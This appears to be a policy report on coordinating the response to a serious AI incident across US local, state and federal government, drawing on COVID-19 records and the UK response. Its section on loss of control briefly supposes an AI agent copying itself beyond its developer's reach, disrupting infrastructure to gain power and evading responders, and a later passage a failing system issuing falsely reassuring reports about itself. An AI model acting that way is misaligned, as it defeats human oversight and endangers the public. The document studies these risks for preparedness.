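# Coordinating the response to a serious AI incident across local, state and national government

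## Who is in charge in an American emergency, and what a serious AI incident is

A serious AI incident is an event in which the use, misuse or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes deaths or major damage, or disrupts essential services. The United States has no single plan for how cities, states and federal agencies would handle one together. They would start from the country's general emergency system, which is also used for tornadoes, chemical spills and epidemics and rests on a long-standing division of power between the states and the federal government.

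Emergency managers describe that system as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026), a report for Congress, describes it as a bottom-up system. The people nearest the event act first, and help comes from further away when the nearer level runs short and asks for it.

### From city hall to the president

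When a chemical plant catches fire, the city's fire and police departments respond. If they need more help, the city asks neighbouring towns and the county, often under agreements that already settle pay and liability. How much a county can do on its own initiative depends on the state. Counties in Texas and Wyoming have only the powers the state has granted them, while those in Oregon and Kansas run their own affairs within limits the state sets.

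When the county runs short of resources, the governor steps in, usually by declaring a state emergency. The declaration frees state money, staff and equipment, and gives the governor emergency powers such as ordering an evacuation, banning price gouging or buying supplies without the usual competitive bidding. The governor also commands the state's National Guard, unless the president has called it into federal service. Each state writes its own emergency law, so the details vary.

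A governor's declaration also lets a state get help from other states. The main channel for this aid is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. The state in trouble posts a request, other states offer people or equipment, the two sides sign an agreement, and the state that received the help reimburses the others afterwards. Stienstra and colleagues report that 15,146 people went on 541 EMAC missions to 24 states between January 2024 and May 2025. Most were police, search and rescue teams, medics, firefighters and public works crews.

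State and local authorities handle most emergencies themselves. They managed 28,469 incidents in the 2025 fiscal year. Governors declared 439 emergencies or disasters, and the president declared 61 major disasters, or roughly one for every 470 incidents.

For those few, the governor asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the federal law on disaster aid. (Tribal governments can ask directly.) The request goes through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), normally within 30 days and after state and federal staff have surveyed the damage together, which can take weeks. After an obvious catastrophe the governor can ask before the survey is finished. The governor must show that the state has put its own emergency plan to work and that the event is still beyond it. FEMA makes a recommendation, and the president alone decides. The act provides for two kinds of declaration,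 which FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* sets side by side:

| | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any occasion on which the president finds that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property, health or safety, or avert a catastrophe | A natural event, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that does more damage than the state and its localities can handle |
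| Who can start it | A governor or tribal chief executive; the president alone where the main responsibility is federal | A governor or tribal chief executive |
| What it releases | Debris removal and urgent protective work, mostly as federal staff, equipment and supplies; in rare cases, aid to households | The same, plus money to rebuild roads, utilities and public buildings, a wide range of aid to households, and grants to reduce future risk |
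| Limits | $5 million, above which the president must report to Congress | No such limit; FEMA weighs cost per resident, insurance and other factors before it advises the president |

An emergency declaration is more flexible than a major disaster declaration. A governor can request one before anything has happened if a threat is imminent. A major disaster declaration brings far more money, but only for a fixed list of causes, and a software failure that caused no fire, flood or explosion would be hard to fit under any of them.

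### Who gives the orders at the scene

None of this puts Washington in command of the response. At the scene, American responders use a system called incident command. California fire services developed it in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies had struggled to work together on wildfires. One person, the incident commander, sets the objectives. Separate sections under the commander run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Titles and forms are the same everywhere, so a crew from another county can join the work within the hour. States and cities must adopt the system to qualify for federal preparedness grants.

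A single commander works when one agency is clearly responsible for the problem, but often no single agency is. When a tanker spills oil in a harbour, for example, the Coast Guard, the state's environmental agency and the port city each have legal powers that the others lack. They then form a unified command, in which they agree on one set of objectives and one plan while each continues to direct its own people. Unified command depends on agreement and does not itself give any member the power to overrule the others.

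The federal government provides help through fifteen emergency support functions. These are standing groups of agencies that each cover one subject, such as transport, firefighting or communications, and have a coordinator. The Department of Energy coordinates power, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates medical care. A state can therefore ask for a result, such as drinking water for 20,000 people, without knowing which federal office can supply it.

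### Why Washington supports and does not command

This arrangement comes from the Constitution, which limits the federal government to the powers it grants. The states kept the general power to protect health, safety and order, which lawyers call the police power, so a governor can close bars or evacuate a coastline and a president ordinarily cannot.

The Supreme Court has also held, in *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997), that Congress may not force state governments to carry out a federal programme. *Printz* concerned a law that made local sheriffs run background checks on people buying handguns. Under this rule against commandeering, a president who thinks a state is botching its response cannot order its health commissioner or state police to act differently.

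The federal government can still send its own agents, take the National Guard into federal service, override state laws that conflict with federal ones, and attach conditions to its funding. It now uses funding conditions heavily. FEMA has said that states must comply with President Trump's voting and immigration policies to qualify for one of the main homeland security grants, and a group of states and cities has sued over the requirement. Congress can also regulate companies directly, which may be the most important power in an AI incident because the commandeering rule protects state and local officials but not software firms. An agency would still need a statute authorizing it to give a company orders.

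The president must wait for a governor's request before declaring an emergency, with one real exception. When the main responsibility is federal, the president may declare one without a request, as President Clinton did in 1995 after the bombing of a federal office building in Oklahoma City.

### FEMA in late 2026

Federal help has become harder to rely on. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order saying that states, localities and individuals should take charge of preparedness. He had already suggested that FEMA might "go away", and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, cut its staff and spending. The danger of abolition has passed. States Newsroom's *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) reports that the agency is filling posts and restoring programmes, and that in August 2026 the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as its first permanent administrator of Trump's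 second term. Hamilton had lost the acting job in May 2025 after opposing abolition. In September a federal judge ruled that the administration's plan to halve FEMA's workforce was unlawful (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). The administration is still pushing states to take on more responsibility, however. *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) quotes a recording from October in which Hamilton told state officials to build the reserves and capabilities to handle most disasters without federal help, and said that changes could begin within six months. Hamilton also promised a "national mutual aid" scheme in which states would help each other recover. FEMA was still approving aid for storms, but states could not predict which requests would succeed. A Politico analysis in March found that Trump had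 granted 89% of requests from Republican-led states and 23% from Democratic-led ones. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, thinks politics is only part of the explanation. Many of the refusals concerned snow, which the administration no longer wants to pay for, and Fugate had seen no refusal of a truly catastrophic disaster, only of "smaller marginal" ones.

States vary widely in their ability to fill the gap. Stienstra and colleagues cite one survey in which state emergency management and homeland security staffs range from 22 people in Wyoming to 1,878 in California. Another, covering 37 states, found 16 with layoffs or hiring freezes and about one post in seven vacant. Some states rely on federal money for almost all of their emergency agency's budget, with the federal share reaching 99.4% in one case. Tennessee has set up a fund for disasters that get no federal aid, but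 legislators gave it $44.2 million of the $100 million the governor requested. Lynn Budd, who heads the national association of state emergency managers, supports such funds but says that states cannot build them quickly.

### What counts as a serious AI incident

The most widely used definitions were published in 2024 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly disrupts critical infrastructure or harms people's health, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it causes death or grave harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does serious damage to rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster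 is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

Read strictly, the word "irreversible" would exclude a four-day power cut from the infrastructure heading if the power came back, although any deaths in it would count under the first heading. Emergency managers have to respond to the power cut either way, so for their purposes disruption of essential services is enough to count. They also have little to do with violations of rights, which go to regulators and courts. The test for a disaster is nearly the Stafford Act's test for federal help, which is whether the event has exceeded the resources of the place it struck. A serious AI incident can be far smaller than that, such as one death in one hospital.

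Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of life as firms connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. Most would cost between millions and billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe. If Jackson is right, a typical serious AI incident would be the kind of mid-sized event for which federal aid is now least certain.

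Serious AI incidents also differ in how they begin, and three kinds need separating because they call for different people.

In deliberate misuse, someone uses an AI system as a tool to cause harm, such as by writing malware that shuts down a water plant or planning an attack with a pathogen. Much of the response is police work, and the developer's records are a source of evidence about who did it.

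In an accidental failure, nobody intends harm. For example, an update to a widely used model might make the software in several hundred hospitals recommend wrong doses. Jackson lists smaller accidents that have already happened, including agents that wiped companies' code and AI tools that disrupted commercial platforms. The remedy is to find the fault and roll it back while helping every customer work without the system.

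Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it. An agent might copy itself to machines outside the company's reach and keep running. Jackson includes the possibility that a system disrupts infrastructure to gain more power for itself. Emergency services have the least practice with this kind of incident, because the system causing the damage could react to their response.

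In the first hours, a failure, an attack and a runaway agent may look the same from a county emergency centre. If officials treat a failure as a crime, investigators may want to freeze as evidence the machines engineers need to restore. If they treat an attack or a runaway agent as a failure, they may restart the system and let the attacker or agent back in.

### Where an AI incident would strain the system

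Much of the existing emergency system would work unchanged in an AI incident. People without water need bottled water whatever cut it off, and a hospital that has lost its software needs extra nurses whether the cause is a storm or an AI model. This is a strong argument for using all-hazards planning to handle the consequences of an AI incident, but a weaker one for relying on it to find and stop the cause.

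The first difficulty is that disaster aid is tied to location. A Stafford Act declaration names the counties that may receive help, and FEMA measures damage partly by cost per resident of the state. A failing AI service could do moderate harm in all fifty states at once, perhaps too little in any one state to justify a declaration there, even if the national total were enormous. Mutual aid would also suffer, because it assumes that some states are unaffected. EMAC works because a hurricane in Louisiana leaves Ohio's crews free to help, and a national scheme of states helping each other would rely on the same assumption.

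The cause of an AI incident could also remain uncertain for far longer than the cause of a flood. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, operators may be unable to understand a failure while it is happening. An incident commander in a flood has river gauges and a forecast of the crest, but one dealing with a misbehaving model may not know whether the worst is over, or whether switching the model off would do more harm than leaving it on. Because the cause also determines which agencies should lead, agencies that disagree about it will also disagree about who is in command.

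Finally, a private company would probably hold both the controls and the evidence. In most disasters, responders can reach whatever is doing the damage, or at least see it. In an AI incident, the off switch, the activity logs and the few people who understand the model may all be inside one firm, quite possibly in another state, where the affected governor's emergency powers do not apply. Oil spills offer a partial precedent. During the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP staff worked inside the unified command alongside the Coast Guard, under federal law that made BP, as the company responsible, pay for the clean-up and let the government direct it. A cooperative AI company could also end some incidents quickly by withdrawing the model. That would not work if the company had published the model for anyone to download, because copies would be running on other people's machines and neither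 the company nor the government would have a list of where they were.

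## COVID-19 in the United States: authority, supplies and data

COVID-19 was the first emergency in which every American state was under a federal disaster declaration at the same time. A failure in widely used AI software could also affect every state at once. Auditors, congressional researchers and FEMA itself have documented the early months of 2020 in unusual detail.

### Who held which powers

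No single official had authority over the whole response. The first American case was confirmed on January 20, 2020, and over the next two months officials at every level of government began to use separate legal powers.

| Who | Source of the power | First major use in 2020 | What it allowed, and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of health and human services | Public Health Service Act | January 31 | Leads the federal medical response; has little money for it and cannot order other departments to act |
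| President | National Emergencies Act | March 13 | Unlocks emergency powers in other laws; adds no money or powers of its own |
| President, through FEMA | Stafford Act | March 13 | Pays for state and local protective work and lets FEMA assign tasks to other agencies; cannot close a business |
| Governors | State emergency and health laws | March 19, first statewide stay-at-home order (California) | Can close businesses and restrict movement inside the state, subject to its courts and legislature |
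| Local health officers | State health codes | March 16, San Francisco Bay Area | Can isolate patients and close premises; in many states the governor can overrule them |

The powers that most changed daily life belonged to states and localities. On March 16 the health officers of six Bay Area counties and the city of Berkeley told nearly seven million people to stay at home, three days before California extended the rule to the whole state. By the end of May, 42 states and territories had issued mandatory stay-at-home orders. On April 13 President Trump claimed "total" authority over reopening, but three days later he told the governors that they would make their own decisions.

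States and cities also fought over who could set restrictions. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order on May 13, so counties that wanted restrictions had to write their own. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, barred cities from requiring masks and sued Atlanta in July for requiring them.

### The exercise of August 2019

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had rehearsed a pandemic months earlier. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a four-day exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional groups, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of influenza out of China, the first American case appeared in Chicago, and forecasters expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The exercise began at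 the point in the scenario 47 days after that first case.

Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response to a pandemic, but the exercise showed that it could neither order other departments to act nor pay them. FEMA can do both in a hurricane, because a Stafford Act declaration lets it assign work to other agencies and pay them from the Disaster Relief Fund. Participants doubted that the act covered a pandemic, since its definition of a major disaster does not mention disease. The main federal plans also did not explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in the lead.

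FEMA staff asked HHS what help to send for problems outside medicine and often got no answer before the exercise ended, because a useful answer required someone who understood both influenza and its wider effects. The two agencies kept their information in different systems and sent separate briefings to the White House, so it was unclear which were official. States did not know where to send requests or why federal officials turned some down. Officers from other agencies posted to HHS's operations centre did pass information quickly, and participants wanted more of them.

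HHS finished the report in January 2020 and restricted its circulation. *The New York Times* published a draft that March, and HHS released the final version in September in response to a records request. The report identified the problems correctly, but it came too late for anyone to rewrite the plans before the real virus arrived.

### From HHS to FEMA

*FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), a report for Congress, dates each change in who led the federal response. On January 29 Trump set up a White House task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar, who declared a public health emergency two days later. On February 26 Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the whole federal effort, while Azar remained chairman of the task force. FEMA was not a member of the task force. In early March it told Congress that it was not preparing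 for a Stafford Act declaration, and it declined to testify at a hearing because it did not think it had much to say.

On March 13, 2020, HHS issued the government's COVID-19 response plan, which named HHS as the lead agency. The same day, Trump declared the first nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act and told FEMA to coordinate aid under HHS's lead. Five days later, he told FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, that FEMA would lead instead. FEMA took over on March 19, 59 days after the first confirmed U.S. case.

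Neither FEMA nor HHS rewrote the six-day-old plan. DHS OIG's *Lessons Learned from FEMA’s Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, compares the plan with what happened. Under the plan, HHS's regional offices handled requests from states and HHS decided where the supplies would come from, but FEMA ended up doing both. The two agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group of four senior officials to make the main decisions, but many staff did not know which decisions had to go to it. HHS also moved eight task forces into FEMA's national coordination centre, where they worked alongside FEMA teams that were organised differently. FEMA later accepted that its plans had never provided for it to lead in a pandemic and that this had weakened its coordination.

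In May and June, FEMA began handing some of the work back to HHS to prepare for hurricane season, though FEMA kept a leading role in the response. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the handover of supply work was unclear.

FEMA's takeover still brought the money and the working relationships with states that HHS had lacked in the exercise. FEMA had spent about $90 billion on the pandemic by the end of 2021, and its national centre stayed at the highest level of activation for 426 days. Mark Ghilarducci, then director of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told Congress that FEMA had worked hard to be responsive given how late it took over, and praised the federal staff posted to the state's operations centre. But the speed weakened control over spending. HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response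 Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments* reports that in April 2026 FEMA had yet to close 22 of the inspector general's 45 recommendations on its pandemic funds.

### Masks, ventilators and fifty buyers

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of medicines and equipment for states and localities whose own supplies run out. Its managers told auditors that it could not supply every state at once. According to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020), HHS had distributed most of the stockpile's protective equipment within a month of the pandemic's start. American hospitals bought most of their gowns and gloves abroad, and other countries were trying to buy them too.

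On March 19, the day FEMA took the lead, Trump said that the federal government was not a "shipping clerk" and that governors should find supplies themselves. The governors then bought in the same market, often from the same sellers. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared buying ventilators to "being on eBay with 50 other states" and complained that FEMA had then joined the bidding and pushed prices up further. One hospital administrator told HHS's inspector general in late March that masks had risen from 50 cents to $6 each. Massachusetts lost an order of three million masks, which its governor, Charlie Baker, said federal authorities had confiscated at the Port of New York. The state then borrowed the New England Patriots' team plane to fetch more than a million from China. Maryland paid about $9.5 million for 500,000 test kits from South Korea and had the National Guard protect them,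 partly for fear that the federal government would take them. The kits proved unusable, and replacements cost roughly $2.5 million more.

Some of this took initiative that a central buyer might not have shown. But when the total supply cannot grow for several weeks, an extra bidder mostly changes who gets the goods and at what price. For that reason, seven north-eastern states agreed in early May to buy together.

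A fair federal allocation would have reduced the pressure to bid, and FEMA tried to provide one. It had a clear procedure for ventilators. States reported their intensive care beds, how full they were and what spare ventilators they had. FEMA staff checked the answers against other data and gave reasons when they refused a request. FEMA had no written procedure for masks, gowns and gloves. Officials told the auditors that they had considered cases, deaths, hospital beds and vulnerable populations, but could not say how much weight they had given each. FEMA's ten regional offices, unsure what headquarters wanted to know, produced 23 different kinds of report.

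The request records were also poor. States filed requests in WebEOC, FEMA's crisis management software, which let users leave fields incomplete and enter the same request twice. Some states had not filed a request in five years. DHS OIG found 384 duplicates among 4,280 requests. On March 28 one state asked for six million N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out virus particles. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded 1.4 million as delivered, and its officials could not say afterwards what had happened to the rest.

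Staff cleaned the data by hand before showing them to decision-makers, and the cleaned file contained only 2,772 requests. It listed 37.3 million gloves supplied, compared with 136.3 million in WebEOC, and 5.2 million gowns, compared with 0.6 million. The figures differed partly because the cleaned file also counted deliveries from the stockpile. But nobody had recorded the cleaning steps, so neither FEMA nor the auditors could tell which figures were right.

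#### Project Air Bridge

FEMA paid to fly medical supplies from Asian factories for six large distributors, which cut the journey from about 36 days to four. The first flight landed in New York on March 29 and the last in Ohio on June 30. FEMA spent $237.6 million and moved 1.1 billion items, mostly gloves, masks and gowns. In return, the distributors agreed to send at least half of the cargo to customers in areas the government had marked as priorities, and they could sell the rest as usual.

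According to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site, the inspector general's auditors who reviewed the project could confirm that only 35% had reached health facilities in those areas. FEMA had not defined the terms well enough to hold the companies to them. The auditors also concluded that the flights had added to the distributors' already large and growing stocks and had done little to reduce the worst shortages. FEMA objected that hospital staff had been short of equipment and that supply chains had been failing. The auditors did not deny either point, but they doubted that the flights had been a good remedy. A January 2021 report, described by Federal News Network, found that neither FEMA nor HHS had understood the domestic supply chain at the start.

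#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, control who receives scarce goods, and pay firms to build new capacity. Trump gave agencies these powers for medical supplies in a series of orders that began on March 18.

By the end of September agencies had put priority ratings on 25 medical contracts with an initial value of about $3.3 billion. Nine were for 180,906 ventilators, and twelve were for 889 million N95 and similar masks. About 44% of the ventilators were to come from two partnerships between ventilator makers and car makers, General Electric with Ford and Ventec with General Motors. HHS reported that most of the ventilators had arrived by September, but few could have come in time for the spring. The number of patients in New York's hospitals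 peaked in mid-April, and the General Motors contract, which HHS announced on April 8, called for about 6,000 machines by June 1 and 30,000 by the end of August.

A priority rating helps a buyer only if competing buyers don't have one. More than ten companies with rated contracts were trying to buy meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 masks, at the same time, and federal agencies had to meet to deal with the consequences. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (June 2025) found that the government had issued only one allocation order, which controls who gets scarce goods, between 2018 and 2024. In April 2020, HHS used that order to make two companies sell it the masks they had imported. Adding capacity was slower still, with 12 of 18 projects to expand domestic production not due to finish until 2021. In September 2020, FEMA still had open requests for 149.3 million nitrile gloves and 8.8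 million gowns.

The federal government could also apply the Defense Production Act to companies affected by state or local action. On April 28, after outbreaks had shut several meat plants, Trump extended its use to food, and a week later the Agriculture Department published letters telling plants to stay open or reopen under federal health guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*.

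Congress has to keep renewing most of these powers. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that they lapsed in October and November 2025, and the extension that followed ran only to September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them for another five years.

#### Ventilators on loan

States shared ventilators more successfully than they bought them. In early April, when New York feared that it would need 30,000, Oregon sent it 140, Washington State returned more than 400 to the federal stockpile, and California lent 500 for use elsewhere. By mid-April the number of patients in New York's hospitals had levelled off, and the state sent 100 ventilators to Michigan and 50 to Maryland.

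States could lend each other ventilators because the epidemic reached them at different times. Oregon could spare machines in April because its own hospitals were not busy, and it had reason to expect them back before it needed them. Ventilators are also reusable, unlike masks and gloves, which states made no comparable effort to share.

### Counting cases and beds

The federal government needed accurate figures on infections and hospital beds to decide where to send supplies. State law required laboratories and doctors to report cases to a county or state health department. Counties investigated the cases, and states added up the results and sent the totals, along with a separate form on each patient, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal disease agency within HHS. Reporting to the CDC was voluntary, and states differed in what they counted and when.

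The earliest case counts mostly reflected how many people had been able to get a test. The CDC began sending test kits to state laboratories in early February, but the kits gave unreliable results at many of them. Federal regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until February 29. For weeks, officials had no good way of knowing how far the virus had spread.

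Later the volume of results overwhelmed the reporting system. In July, Houston's health department was still receiving large numbers of test results by fax. The patient forms that reached the CDC were often missing much of the information requested. Of the 1.3 million cases that the agency analysed for the period up to May 30, 45% gave the patient's race and ethnicity and 22% said whether the patient had other illnesses, so federal officials could not reliably tell who was most at risk. In May it emerged that the CDC and several states had been adding antibody tests, which detect past infection, to the count of tests for current infection, which made testing look more extensive than it was.

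The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that journalists at *The Atlantic* helped to start in March, copied figures from every state's website each day and for some time published the only complete national count of tests. News organisations and parts of the federal government used its data. The project worked because the states had already published their numbers, but it could not correct the errors that some states made.

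In California, a server outage on July 25, 2020, and an expired digital certificate, which blocked results from one large laboratory company, left nearly 300,000 records waiting to be processed in the state's system. On August 3, while those records were still unprocessed, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that new cases had fallen by about a fifth. County health officers, whose staff trace contacts from those records, had been working with incomplete lists and could not tell what was missing. The state's health director resigned within a week of the announcement.

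From late March the federal government asked hospitals to report their beds and COVID-19 patients every day. They could report through the CDC's existing hospital network, a system that the company TeleTracking ran for HHS, or their state. On July 10 HHS told them to stop using the CDC's network from July 15. It wanted one complete set of figures, partly to decide which hospitals would get remdesivir, an antiviral drug then in short supply.

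Hospitals had five days to switch to the new federal system, as the number of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals approached 60,000. The CDC's public page of hospital data disappeared, then came back after protests, but without new figures. Missouri and Idaho temporarily lost their own public reports, which had relied on the old system. Outside analysts found that the new federal numbers fluctuated erratically and differed from those the states were publishing. Many public health experts also suspected a political motive, because the change took the data away from the CDC while the White House was openly in conflict with the agency.

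The system later improved. In August HHS made reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes on which nearly every hospital depends, and by the end of the year most hospitals were reporting daily. In December HHS began publishing figures for individual hospitals, which the CDC had never done. By January 2021 the COVID Tracking Project's organisers considered the federal hospital figures the most reliable data of the pandemic. The July change worsened the figures for several weeks of one surge but had improved them by the next. Much of the damage came from the short notice, and HHS could have avoided it by running both systems together for a month.

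### Did it help that states went their own way?

The dispute over state variation began in the spring of 2020 and has not ended. Defenders of variation say that places had different epidemics and needed different rules. Wyoming recorded its first death on April 13, the day New York's total passed 10,000. A national closure in March would have shut Wyoming's shops for very little benefit. Defenders also cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. On this view, states can try different approaches and copy whatever works.

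Critics reply that a virus crosses state lines, so one state's experiment puts the others at risk. They add that many of the differences between states had little to do with local conditions. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph et al., 2021) compared the dates on which states adopted social distancing measures in March 2020. Republican governors, and governors of states with more Trump supporters, acted later than governors of other states whose epidemics looked similar.

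The best-known estimate of the deaths caused by delay comes from Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*. They fitted a transmission model to case and death counts from every county and to data on travel between counties, then reran it with the same fall in transmission one week earlier. The rerun had more than 30,000 fewer deaths by May 3. This is strong evidence about the effect of delay but weaker evidence about the effect of variation between states, because every county in the model acts a week sooner. A uniform national order that came late would have done no better than late state orders.

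*Interdependence and the Cost of Uncoordinated Responses to COVID-19* (Holtz, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) combined phone location records with data on Facebook friendships to measure how far a closure in one state changed behaviour in others. When a third of the states with close social or geographic ties to a given state told people to stay at home, that state's residents reduced their movements about as much as they would have under an order from their own state. States therefore had an interest in other states' rules but no say in them. The study did not measure infections or deaths.

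Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, estimated the effect of lockdown orders using phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses, comparing neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. Most people stayed away because they were afraid, often before any order required it. If so, both sides of the debate over the orders have exaggerated their importance, at least in the first wave.

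Differences in local rules did provide some evidence about masks. In July 2020 Kansas required masks but let counties opt out, and most did. *Trends in County-Level COVID-19 Incidence in Counties With and Without a Mask Mandate* (2020), by CDC and state researchers, found that by late August the rate of new cases had fallen by 6% in the 24 counties that kept the rule and doubled in the 81 that did not. A uniform rule would not have allowed this comparison. The evidence is only suggestive, because the counties chose for themselves and those with mandates still had the higher rate at the end. The results took weeks to collect and appeared in November, and few governors who had already decided against a mandate changed their minds.

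*Assessing COVID-19 Pandemic Policies and Behaviours* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) covers the longest period, following the states until July 2022. Adjusted for age and underlying illness, the death rate was 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii and 581 in Arizona. States with less poverty, more education and more trust between people did better. Protective mandates were associated with fewer infections, but vaccination had the clearest link with fewer deaths. States that imposed more restrictions did not have lower overall economic output, although restaurant closures were associated with lower employment. These are correlations among the 50 states and Washington, DC, which differed in many ways, so they cannot show what a single national policy would have achieved.

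Together, the studies provide good evidence that states should have acted earlier and coordinated with their neighbours, but much weaker evidence that identical rules everywhere would have saved lives. The evidence against competition for supplies is more straightforward, because one state's gain was usually another's loss and nobody learned anything useful from the competition.

### What carries over to an AI incident

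During the pandemic, Trump used the Stafford Act to declare a nationwide emergency without waiting for governors to ask, because he considered the main responsibility federal. A president could try the same after a nationwide AI failure. Major disaster declarations, which brought more money, would be harder to apply to a software failure. Lee and colleagues point out that even a disease qualified only under a broad reading of the phrase "any natural catastrophe".

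Uncertainty about the cause would do more harm in an AI incident than it did in 2020. By March of that year nobody in government doubted that a virus was responsible, and the argument over who should lead was about whether medicine or logistics mattered more. In an AI incident, officials could disagree about the cause, and therefore about whether the FBI, CISA (the civilian federal cyber defence agency) or a specialist regulator should lead. The agency that understood AI models best would probably be in HHS's position in Crimson Contagion, with everyone asking it questions and no money or authority to send help. Posting officers to other agencies' operations centres worked well in that exercise and cost little, so it would be easy to copy.

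A serious AI incident could also cause shortages everywhere at once, as COVID-19 did, although the scarce items would be different. If hospitals across the country lost their software, every region would need engineers to restore it and extra staff to work on paper in the meantime. The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so while it is in force an agency could in principle require a recovery firm to serve hospitals before retailers. That would change who is served first but would not add engineers. Lending between states would be harder than it was with ventilators, because a fault that spreads in one software update reaches every state on the same day. However, engineers can sometimes undo a bad update within hours, and the shortage would then end as quickly as it began.

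The pandemic suggests that a single reporting channel and a common form need to be in place before an emergency. HHS eventually got good hospital figures because it could threaten hospitals' federal payments, but even then it took months. In an AI incident, the government would usually have to compel the developer, which holds the logs. The California backlog is a closer parallel to an AI incident, since a failing AI system can also produce falsely reassuring reports about itself.

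Other parts of the pandemic response have no counterpart in an AI incident. The federal government had almost two months after the first confirmed case before FEMA took over the response, and the Crimson Contagion exercise began on day 47 of its simulated outbreak. Officials responding to an AI incident might have only an afternoon. They could not try one lead agency and then another, or wait to see how one state fared before deciding what to do in the next.

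Every state had a health department in January 2020, with more than two thousand local departments beneath them. These departments were short of staff and often relied on fax machines, but they had laboratories and legal powers to close a building, and the law required doctors to report certain diseases to them. A mayor who suspected that an AI system was injuring people would have no comparable local office to call.

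## The United Kingdom's COVID-19 response and China's emergency plans for AI

Much of the American trouble in 2020 arose because no one could give orders to everyone involved. The United Kingdom and China both have stronger central governments, which might remedy this. The British Parliament can make law on any subject for the whole country, and no written constitution protects local powers from it. China's central leadership chooses the people who run the provinces and can tell them what to do. A public inquiry has spent more than four years examining how the British system handled COVID-19. China is relevant here mainly for its plans, because it has begun to include artificial intelligence in its national emergency system.

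### Who runs a British emergency

As in America, local services handle most emergencies. In England and Wales the police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies plan together in 42 local resilience forums, whose boundaries follow police areas. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires members to assess risks, write plans and share information, but the forums have no legal powers of their own. In an emergency, the same organisations form a coordinating group that works much like an American unified command.

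If the emergency is too large for local responders to handle, one ministry takes over as the "lead government department". For a pandemic that is the Department of Health and Social Care. Ministers from several departments meet in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own elected governments, known as devolved governments, which run health policy there. England has no such government, so in 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, spoke for the whole UK on some questions and only for England on others.

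The 2004 act also contains powers that an American president lacks, though no government has ever used them. If an emergency threatens lives or disrupts health services, communications, transport, or supplies of food, water, energy or money, ministers can issue temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. Parliament must approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days. An AI failure that closed hospitals would fit the act's definition of an emergency far more easily than the Stafford Act's list of major disasters, and ministers could probably use the powers to make a company withdraw a model.

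In 2020 ministers relied instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains that because public health is devolved, each of the four governments set its own restrictions. The ministers' choice of law was largely why the United Kingdom responded to the pandemic almost as a federation.

### Planning for influenza

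Before the pandemic, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the COVID-19 inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1*, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only strategy dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. The strategy paid too little attention to stopping a disease from spreading, and officials virtually abandoned it the first time they used it. The country had no system for testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and remains, the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen. The mistake was to plan for almost nothing else, even though another coronavirus had caused a large hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

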